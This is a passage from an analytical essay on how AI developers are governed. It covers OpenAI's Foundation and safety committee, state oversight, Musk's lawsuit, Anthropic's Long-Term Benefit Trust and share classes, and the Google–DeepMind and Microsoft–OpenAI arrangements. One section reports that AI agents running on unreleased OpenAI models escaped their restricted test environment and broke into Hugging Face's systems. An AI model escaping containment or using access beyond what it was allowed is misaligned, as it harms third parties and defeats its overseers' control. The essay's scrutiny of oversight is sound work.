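This left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with a large fortune and much less authority over the business. It is hard to say whether the nonprofit got a fair price, because OpenAI has not disclosed the full details of the old profit caps or the value of the right to extra shares.

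### Who appoints and removes directors

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives its board the sole power to appoint directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the power to remove them. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that Bonta's office signed with OpenAI, uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint.

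Not For Private Gain points out that the company's certificate of incorporation lets other investors remove directors too. They need two-thirds of the stockholders' votes and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the deal closed, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If the Foundation had voted against a removal at that point, its opponents would have needed about 90% of the remaining votes (66.7 divided by 74), which they couldn't have reached without Microsoft. Even if they had succeeded, the Foundation would have chosen the replacement.

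The Foundation's position is strong on paper, but almost the same people sit on both boards. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was also a director of the company. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". It also means that directors who approved a risky plan at the company would have to decide, at the Foundation, whether to dismiss themselves. The main remedy in the undertakings is annual training on how the two sets of duties differ, which seems weak.

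The Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and under the memorandum its own board decides whether to give them up.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can halt

The committee belongs to the Foundation. Under the memorandum, it oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model has passed the tests in OpenAI's own safety framework. A separate contract must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

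The text is clearest about the committee's power to stop releases. Whether the committee can also stop a training run or an internal test depends on how broadly one reads its power to require "mitigation measures". The answer may be in the contract or in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority, but OpenAI has published neither.

On safety and security issues, the committee's members and the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard stockholders' financial interests. This replaces the ordinary balancing duty. The hypothetical developer's directors could count the $500 million in extra profit as a reason to release early, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the stockholders' gain and ask which choice better ensures that AGI benefits humanity.

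Directors could still make the profitable choice, because they might sincerely believe that users will benefit from the model, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to achieve its mission. The Foundation also benefits financially from growth. It will receive significant extra shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" issue. The coalition has asked, for example, whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

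Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use any of these powers. Weissman, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called its control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This overlooks the nonprofit's attempt to do so in November 2023. Kolter gave some better evidence in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

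The testimony shows that the committee does more than approve what the company sends it. But Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that Kolter did not say when or why the delays happened. Any company would accept a two-week delay that did little harm to its business. Without knowing how much the delays affected the business, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept a commitment under pressure or simply adjusted its schedule.

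### What each attorney general can enforce

California's memorandum is a contract, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in control of the company, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The notice period gives the state time to hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, and to go to court, but it doesn't give the state a veto. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter.

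Delaware's attorney general has a broader role in principle, because she represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Her condition for not objecting to the deal was that OpenAI give very similar undertakings, including the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI must also notify her before significantly changing its governance.

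Not For Private Gain argues that both officials could also sue if the Foundation's directors breached their duty to the charity, for instance by keeping company directors who undermined the mission or by letting the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This goes further than the law for ordinary public benefit corporations, where only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty. Still, an attorney general who merely disagreed with a release would probably lose. The state would need to show that directors had broken an undertaking or breached their duty, and directors who looked at the evidence and honestly judged the risk acceptable would have a good defence.

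Some undertakings would also be hard to enforce. OpenAI had to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, and the Charter includes the promise to stop competing and assist a rival. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain argues that it doesn't legally bind the company.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce the original mission in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he filed a federal suit claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the charity by building a for-profit business on top of it. He also sued Microsoft. According to the Daily Journal, he accused it of aiding the breach with $13 billion in investments.

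The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors had answered only the questions about time limits. Musk said he would appeal.

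The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The three-year time limit reached back from Musk's filing to August 2021, when the capped-profit company was already two years old. A donor who waits to see whether an unusual structure works may have lost the right to sue by the time it fails.

### The Foundation's first year

In July 2026 two directors joined both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive. There was no public sign that anyone on its staff worked on overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation at the Musk trial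 as a "grantmaking organization".

Its oversight faced a much harder test the same month. During internal security tests, hundreds of AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had seen warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain's timeline, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later.

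These were safety decisions, on which directors may consider only the mission. But nothing public shows that any director knew about them at the time. If none did, the rule could have had little effect. The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, was also of little use because OpenAI hadn't released the models. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment therefore suggests that the foundation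 was not looking for a compliant member.

Christiano's appointment also bears on OpenAI's promise that, within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation would have a second director, besides Kolter, who did not serve on the company's board. He meets the requirement as Delaware describes it, but the Californian text calls for a "current" Foundation director, and he wasn't one when OpenAI signed it. If "current" means current in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have given up a seat on the company's board. Adding an independent expert arguably serves the purpose just as well, though it doesn't reduce the number of earlier directors who sit on both boards.

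Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August, served a subpoena in late September, and sued both the Foundation and the company in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which would apply equally to a developer not controlled by a charity. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. If true, this considerably weakens the October 2025 agreement, because the attorney general depends on OpenAI for much of the information needed to enforce it.

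### What a stock market listing would alter

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to create more Class N shares, and generally to give any other class a vote in electing directors.

But selling new shares would shrink the Foundation's 26% stake. Not For Private Gain estimates that a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 may already have cut it to about 22%. Investors would then need about 86% of the other votes to remove a director over the Foundation's objection, down from 90%. If the stake fell to 15%, they would need 78%. Removal would still be difficult, and harder to organize among thousands of public stockholders than among a few large ones.

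A stock market listing would also let small investors pool their holdings to sue over the balancing duty. They would struggle to challenge a safety delay this way, because the company's certificate forbids directors from considering stockholders' profits in such decisions.

The bigger danger is that OpenAI renegotiates the agreement before it goes public. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the paper on "Ben & Jerry's risk", told Gioino that if the structure depressed the share price, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general could agree. Campaigners want changes in the opposite direction, and the Economic Security Project published an appeal in which a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before a listing and protect the charity's assets.

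### How far the Ben & Jerry's comparison fits

In an article published in June 2026, Gioino compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board whose members chose their own successors. After the board's 2021 decision on the Israeli licence, several US states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in total, and Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months. Unilever overrode the directors and later spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors made the same mistake in 2023. He said they "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and many like-minded researchers left.

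In both companies, directors whom investors could not remove made a decision that others found intolerable, and ended up with less influence. Both boards also needed the cooperation of people whom their formal powers could not compel.

The causes were different, though. Ben & Jerry's directors took a public stand on a political question and faced a backlash from outside the company. Unilever also had a legal way round the brand's independent board, which controlled only its social mission. OpenAI's board had authority over the whole business, and nobody overruled it. Its directors said they had lost trust in their chief executive, but they gave in to pressure from the company's own staff.

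Fried's claim about the damage to safety is hard to test. Some of the researchers might have left anyway. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and that complaint did not depend on the board's failure. D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman, is still a director. The financial side of the comparison is also weak, because Unilever warned investors about rising costs in the same week as the Israeli announcement, and the warning also hurt its shares.

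Fried says today's directors are "not really constrained any more" than those of 2023. That is roughly right about their legal power to dismiss a chief executive, although investors can now remove a few directors each year. It is less accurate about the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model without affecting anyone's job. Employees have much less reason to walk out over a late release than over the loss of their leader, but they might react much as they did in 2023 if a delay threatened the listing and therefore the value of their shares.

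## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board

Anthropic lets the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group who own none of its shares, choose most of its directors. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, which also appoints directors but owns a large stake in the company, the trustees gain nothing when the share price rises. Their actual power is hard to judge because they have rarely filled all their seats on the board and outsiders haven't seen the agreement that governs the trust. Anthropic's seven founders also gained a majority of the general stockholder vote when the company went public in November 2026.

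### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into its investment documents in 2021 and published the full design in 2023. The company argued that ordinary corporate governance works badly when a product could seriously harm people who never bought it, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Public benefit status allows directors to consider everyone else, but gives them little incentive to do so. Anthropic intended the trust to supply that incentive, since directors chosen by the trustees have a reason to care what the trustees think.

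The LTBT is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so it exists to pursue an aim rather than to manage money for named people. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the anti-poverty group Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so stockholders get no regular vote on who serves.

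Morley and colleagues explained that the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic expected the trust to elect a majority within four years. It phased in the trust's power because it wanted simple governance while it was young and time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. It also created a seat for a director elected by its newer investors, so that their views would continue to be represented directly.

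Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks, for instance by making sure that executives had good reasons to test models for catastrophic dangers before racing to market. It did not expect them to interfere in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The company must also give the trust advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the certificate of incorporation, reports that these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. Notice does not give the trustees a veto, so if they dislike a plan, they have to persuade the directors to stop it or elect different ones.

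### Could stockholders override the trust?

The 2023 design had what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not say how large it was.

Critics soon suggested that the trust might be powerless, because stockholders could perhaps rewrite the rules if they hated something the trustees did. Morley and colleagues had written that the company, and groups of stockholders with enough shares held for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement. The critics worried that this gave investors a second way to put pressure on the trustees.

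The enforcement right has a fairly ordinary explanation. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected their duties, so someone else needs the right to sue. Investors could use that right only if the trustees broke the trust's own rules.

The failsafe is a more serious problem, and its importance depends on the threshold for using it. Commentators later reported that this was 85% of the voting stock. At that level, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could block its use. This protects the trust well against an angry majority, but less well when a decision would cost every investor a lot of money, because nearly all of them might then agree to use the failsafe.

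In October 2026, loops examined the certificate then in force, which anyone can order from the state of Delaware, and found nothing that let stockholders override the trust on their own. Turning Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which is private.

The stock market listing may have made an override harder. If the 85% threshold still applies and includes the founders' new votes, investors could not override the trust as long as most of the founders supported it. If the founders wanted to weaken the trust themselves, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the 49.9% that other voters hold.

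### Years of empty seats

Under the original schedule, the trust could choose two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. It was slow to use this power, electing Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. The board later grew to seven seats, and in February 2026 the trust gained the right to fill four of them.

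The trust's third and fourth choices, who joined the board in 2026, were Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the first Trump White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's announcement did not say who had chosen Liddell, but loops concluded by elimination that the trust had. Narasimhan joined in April, and Kreps resigned on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust therefore had all four of its directors for a little over five weeks. It still hadn't replaced Kreps by late October.

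There may be good reasons for the delays, since few people have the experience to oversee a company this large and many of them work for its customers or competitors. But the trust was entitled to a board majority for almost two years before the share sale and had one for only a few weeks of that time. Anthropic had justified the trust as a way to make better decisions "when the stakes are highest", and the stakes rose a great deal in those two years.

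By October 2026, Shah, who chairs the trust, was the only one of the original five trustees left. Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, was also a trustee. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined. The most recent appointee was Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026). The fifth position was vacant.

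Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The membership supports his view. Christiano had spent his career on how to control advanced AI, whereas the current trustees are known for work in global health, national security, economics and physics. They may be very good at questioning a confident chief executive. But they would probably need someone else to tell them whether a model's test results were reassuring, and if that person worked for Anthropic, the trustees would depend on the company they were supposed to check.

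### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic adopted a new certificate for its listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | A share of profits? | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | Yes | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
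| T | The trust, which has one share | No | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has one share | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including election of the other three directors |
| E | Employees, except the founders | No | A few specified matters |

The founders' 50.1% in this table applies to general matters such as stockholder proposals, on which the trust has no vote. It doesn't help them elect the trust's four directors.

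Some of the largest owners have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a reading of the final prospectus, puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% of the stock and Google's at 13.4%, both in Class N. Their shares generally become Class A if they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer would then get votes, but this would reduce the other Class A holders' share of the 49.9%.

The founders vote their special share as a group, through a limited liability company called the Founder LLC. Its members are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, together with Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. If most of them agree, all 50.1% goes the way they choose. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

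Investors can win a general vote when the founders are divided, but hardly ever otherwise. If an investor proposed that Anthropic relax a safeguard and every Class A holder voted in favour, four founders could still defeat the proposal by 50.1 to 49.9 by directing the Class F share against it. If instead one founder abstained, the other six split evenly, and 60% of Class A votes supported the proposal, Class F would also split 60–40 and the proposal would pass.

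Four founders can have this power while together owning less than 6% of the company. Lichtenberg reported that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that each founder owns roughly 1.4%.

The number of founders needed may also fall as founders leave. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the rule as a majority of the "continuing" founders. If only three remained in the LLC, two of them could cast 50.1% of the vote.

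The founders lose the share once fewer than three of them have been in the LLC for 90 days. Class A holders will then elect the three directors outside the trust's control. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will also divide at that point into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so no single election can replace every director. Class T has no expiry date. The trust would become the most powerful body in the company if it kept its seats filled.

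### When employees get a vote

The trust has less control over one of its four board seats, the "designated" seat. When the trust chooses a director for that seat, or tries to remove one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article.

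Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires a nominating committee to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, so the trust's power over the board allows a founder to sit on the committee that can contest the trust's decisions. She would still need enough support from the other members to contest one.

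Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is roughly right about one seat, which can be enough because the founders' share elects three directors and they need only one more for a majority. If the designated director gradually came to side with management, the trustees might try to remove that director. If the committee then objected and the employees voted to keep the director, the founders' three directors and the designated director could outvote the trust's other three.

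The claim is too strong as a general description, though. The trust picks the other three directors without asking employees, and it proposes the candidates for the designated seat. The founders and employees can't abolish the trust's Class T rights on their own. The board has to propose an amendment to the certificate, and the trust elects most of the board. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would damage its special rights, so the trust would normally have to agree.

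Employees may sometimes be a better check than investors, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they also own shares, so a delayed product could cost them money. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they have a formal way to keep one director they like without threatening to resign.

### A vote to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a profitable model, but one safeguard needs another three months. The board votes on whether to wait. The four directors elected by the trust want to wait, and the other three want to release the model now.

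The board votes four to three for the delay. The founders can't reverse it with their 50.1%, because that vote elects only the three directors who are already on their side, and stockholders can't order the board to release a product. If Dario Amodei released the model anyway, the directors could dismiss him. Investors could sue, but the balancing duty gives directors broad discretion to put safety ahead of three months' profit.

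If the trustees thought the delay was a mistake, they could reverse it by electing directors who would vote for release. Any one of the four directors could also reverse it by changing sides. That might happen quite easily, because the rule against owning shares applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect, and a director who respects the chief executive may find his arguments convincing.

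If one trust director changes sides, the board approves the model's release by four votes to three. The trustees could replace that director and ask the board to vote again. But if the director held the designated seat, the nominating committee could ask the employees to decide, and the model might be on sale before they finished voting.

If one of the trust's seats were empty, as one was in October 2026, the vote would be three to three. According to loops, the certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei, who in this example wants to release the model, would therefore have decided the matter.

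| Board | For delay | For release | Result | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directors, with the trust's four united | 4 | 3 | Delay | The trustees, or one director who changes sides |
| Seven directors, with one of the trust's four in favour of release | 3 | 4 | Release | The trustees, unless employees protect a designated director |
| Six directors, with one trust seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Release, on the chief executive's casting vote | The trustees, if they fill the seat in time |

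The trustees could have reversed this last result by electing a fourth director, but they had already gone five months without doing so. After a release, a new majority could withdraw the model but could not undo what people had already done with it.

The casting vote matters less than the vacancy if executives can release models without board approval, because a motion to delay a release fails on a tie anyway. The casting vote matters more if the board has to approve each release, since a tie would otherwise keep the model off the market.

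An empty seat gives the chief executive more power, whatever he wants to use it for. If the founders had wanted to wait and the trust's directors had wanted to release, the vacancy would have led to a delay. The casting vote was in the certificate that Anthropic replaced when it listed, so it may no longer exist. The vacancy is a danger either way, because three directors don't give the trust a majority.

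### What the trustees have done

The trust's main documented activity is electing directors. The trustees have elected at least three, and very probably four. They chose both members of the board's committee on safety and risk, Narasimhan and Liddell. That committee is the one most directly concerned with dangerous models.

The trust's part in product decisions is harder to establish. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly. As Popular AI noted, Anthropic denies in its filing that the trustees have authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors, who can block a decision if they have the votes.

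The trustees reportedly hear about major launches in advance. They also reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company first gave only to selected organisations in 2026. If so, this is the best evidence that they have influenced how Anthropic releases a model. The evidence would be much stronger if the company's leaders had wanted a wide release and the trustees had talked them out of it, but the leaders may well have preferred a limited release already and given up nothing by following the advice.

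On the day of the listing, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked who gets to say no when profit and the mission conflict. On paper, any four directors can, but there is no public example of four doing so against management's wishes. There is also no public example of the trust removing a director, or of its directors outvoting the founders. Either good relations or a trust that avoids confrontation could explain this record.

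### Who gained power in the listing

Anthropic says in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They needed special shares to keep control. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, an unusually small stake for a founder who is still chief executive. All seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and without Class F they would have lost most of their votes by doing so.

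The trust could already protect the board from investors by electing most of its members. Class F adds protection when stockholders vote directly, such as on a merger or a change to the certificate. Giving up public benefit status, for example, would need the support of both the board and the stockholders. Because the trust elects most of the board and the founders control most of the stockholder vote, neither could normally make that change without the other.

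But this protection reduced investors' influence. Before the listing they had their own seat, held by Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. She was still a director in October, but the founders, through their share, now choose who fills that seat and the two held by the Amodeis. Anthropic had said in 2023 that investors' separate representation would last into the future, but it ended after about three years. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of a stockholder vote.

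Investors seem willing to accept arrangements like this. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control makes companies better, because founders of very promising companies can demand more votes when investors are keen to buy.

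The public has a different reason to worry, which is that the founders, unlike the trustees, have a financial stake in the company. At the offer price of $83 a share, a founder with 240 million shares would hold almost $20 billion in stock, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80% of it. Several founders also run the company day to day. Class F protects their decisions from investors, but it doesn't safeguard the mission if those decisions are mistaken.

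The trust is the only body inside the company with formal power to overrule the founders. Because it can elect most of the board, it could in principle replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the founders' 50.1% could not prevent it. The vacancies and the designated seat matter so much because they weaken the trust.

On their record so far, the trustees seem more likely to do too little than too much. Anthropic's investors can't easily remove a reckless trustee, and Jesse Fried complained to Fortune (2026) that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's were also hard to remove. But unlike those directors, the trustees can't take a public stand on the company's behalf. They also can't run the business, so they would have to find directors willing to carry out a reckless plan, and the employees might get to vote on one of those directors.

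### The missing agreements

In early October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a voting agreement. The trust agreement governs the trustees and presumably contains the failsafe. The trust is apparently also a party to the voting agreement, which might require it to choose certain kinds of directors or even give someone else a say in the choice. Later that month, a few days before Anthropic's filing, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

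The filing and the final prospectus disclosed some details about the trust. Zinner reported, for instance, that trustees appoint new members by majority vote, have no term limit, and must notify the nominating committee before making an appointment. But the public still doesn't have the full text of the agreements, a confirmed figure for the supermajority that can change the trust, or any record of what the trustees have advised and whether executives followed that advice.

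Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission acquires the Class T stock. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This is a weak fallback, because those provisions let directors choose profit over safety in most cases. How such a person could acquire the stock is more important, and may well depend on the trust agreement.

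## Parent companies, investors and suppliers

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic but have no general vote. They can still influence the company because they sell it computing power, finance it and buy its models. Much of the commercial pressure on AI developers works this way. Even without a vote, an investor or supplier can influence the timing of a release if the managers who schedule it know how a delay would affect the next payment.

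A parent company can replace an AI developer's managers. An investor who pays in instalments can withhold the next one if revenue disappoints, and a supplier can sell scarce chips to another buyer. A partner with a licence to the developer's models can release them in its own products before the developer wants them public. A big customer can threaten to leave. VentureBeat reported in August 2025 that two coding products, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was then roughly $5 billion.

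The hypothetical developer from earlier would gain $150 million by breaking its promise to delay a model. Suppose an investor has also agreed to pay it $2 billion once revenue reaches a target, and the delay would postpone that payment by three months. If the developer can borrow the money at 10% a year, waiting costs another $50 million in interest, so it would now gain $200 million by breaking the promise. If nobody will lend to it and a payment for chips is due, the company could lose its computers if it waits.

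### Google and DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 for a reported $400–650 million. Facebook had also negotiated with DeepMind, so DeepMind's founders were in a good position to ask for conditions. They reportedly got Google to agree to an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. 9to5Google, summarizing an investigation by the magazine *1843*, described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind built.

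This would be a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, or Anthropic's trust, which can choose directors, because neither can take a model away from the company that built it. But Google and DeepMind never published the agreement or said who sat on the board, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board ever did anything.

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for more protection. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure normally used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. Fudzilla (2021) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff on a video call. He also told them that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review the laboratory's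 work. Its members included Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, who had moved to Google.

DeepMind had little bargaining power with Alphabet by 2019. It lost £477 million that year, Alphabet waived £1.1 billion of its debts, and nearly all its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. The founders could have resigned, but they would have had to leave the models and computers behind. They had much more bargaining power in 2014, when Google needed their agreement to buy the company.

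Google had a reasonable case for wanting a say too, because it paid for the research and would have faced much of the blame if a product had hurt someone. A legally independent DeepMind would still have needed a rich partner to fund it, and OpenAI's experience with Microsoft suggests that the partner would have wanted something in return.

Google had never publicly promised to make DeepMind independent, so the failed talks didn't break a safety commitment. The ethics arrangement looks more like a rewritten commitment, since the founders had negotiated limits on Google's control and ended up with reviewers who mostly worked for Google. This judgment is provisional, because the 2021 board may not be the one in the secret agreement, and that agreement could still be in force. The promise about who would control AGI is untested, because Google hasn't announced that it has built AGI.

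### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft never owned OpenAI, but unlike most investors, it had the right to use the company's technology. Lokmat Times, citing a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, wrote that Microsoft licensed the technology for Bing, Azure, Office and Windows, and that a few of its teams could see the models' code and weights. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years. These rights made Microsoft's offer in November 2023 to hire OpenAI's staff believable.

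Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021, according to Microsoft. The board was supposed to review any model that reached certain levels of ability before its first release or before either company put it into another product. Microsoft says the companies used this process for GPT-4.

But in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that some had.

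The test's effect on users is less clear. Fortune (2023) found a complaint from a user in India, dated 23 November 2022, about a chatbot called Sydney. The new Bing, which Microsoft launched the following February, used the same name when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that the tests in India had used earlier models. Since only some of the tests included GPT-4, the complaint may have been about a different model.

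*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI's chief executive, reports that Altman didn't tell OpenAI's board about the test. He also told directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

The India test counts as a broken commitment because the rule clearly required a review and Microsoft skipped it, though it is less clear whether either company had promised the public in 2022 to follow the rule. Microsoft's leaders may not have ordered the breach. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, attributes the test to "someone at Microsoft", and Microsoft would probably have been more careful with its denial if its head office had known about the test. Even so, a review board can't do much if one partner has a copy of the model and a team there can launch it without asking.

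OpenAI warned Microsoft that it was too early to publicly release the new Bing chatbot, which was based on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that fixing its strange and inaccurate answers might take time. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* reports that Microsoft went ahead, then quickly limited the chatbot's replies. OpenAI had only given advice, so Microsoft didn't break a promise by ignoring it. But Microsoft wanted to win users from Google's search engine, and its licence allowed it to launch despite OpenAI's warning.

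The companies renegotiated when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The table draws on their joint announcement and on earlier reports of the contract.

| | Before October 2025 | Under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Excluded AGI | Runs to 2032 and includes models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Who decides that OpenAI has built AGI | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI can declare it, but an independent panel of experts must verify it |
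| Selling OpenAI computing power | Microsoft had the first chance to supply new capacity | Microsoft lost that right, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services |
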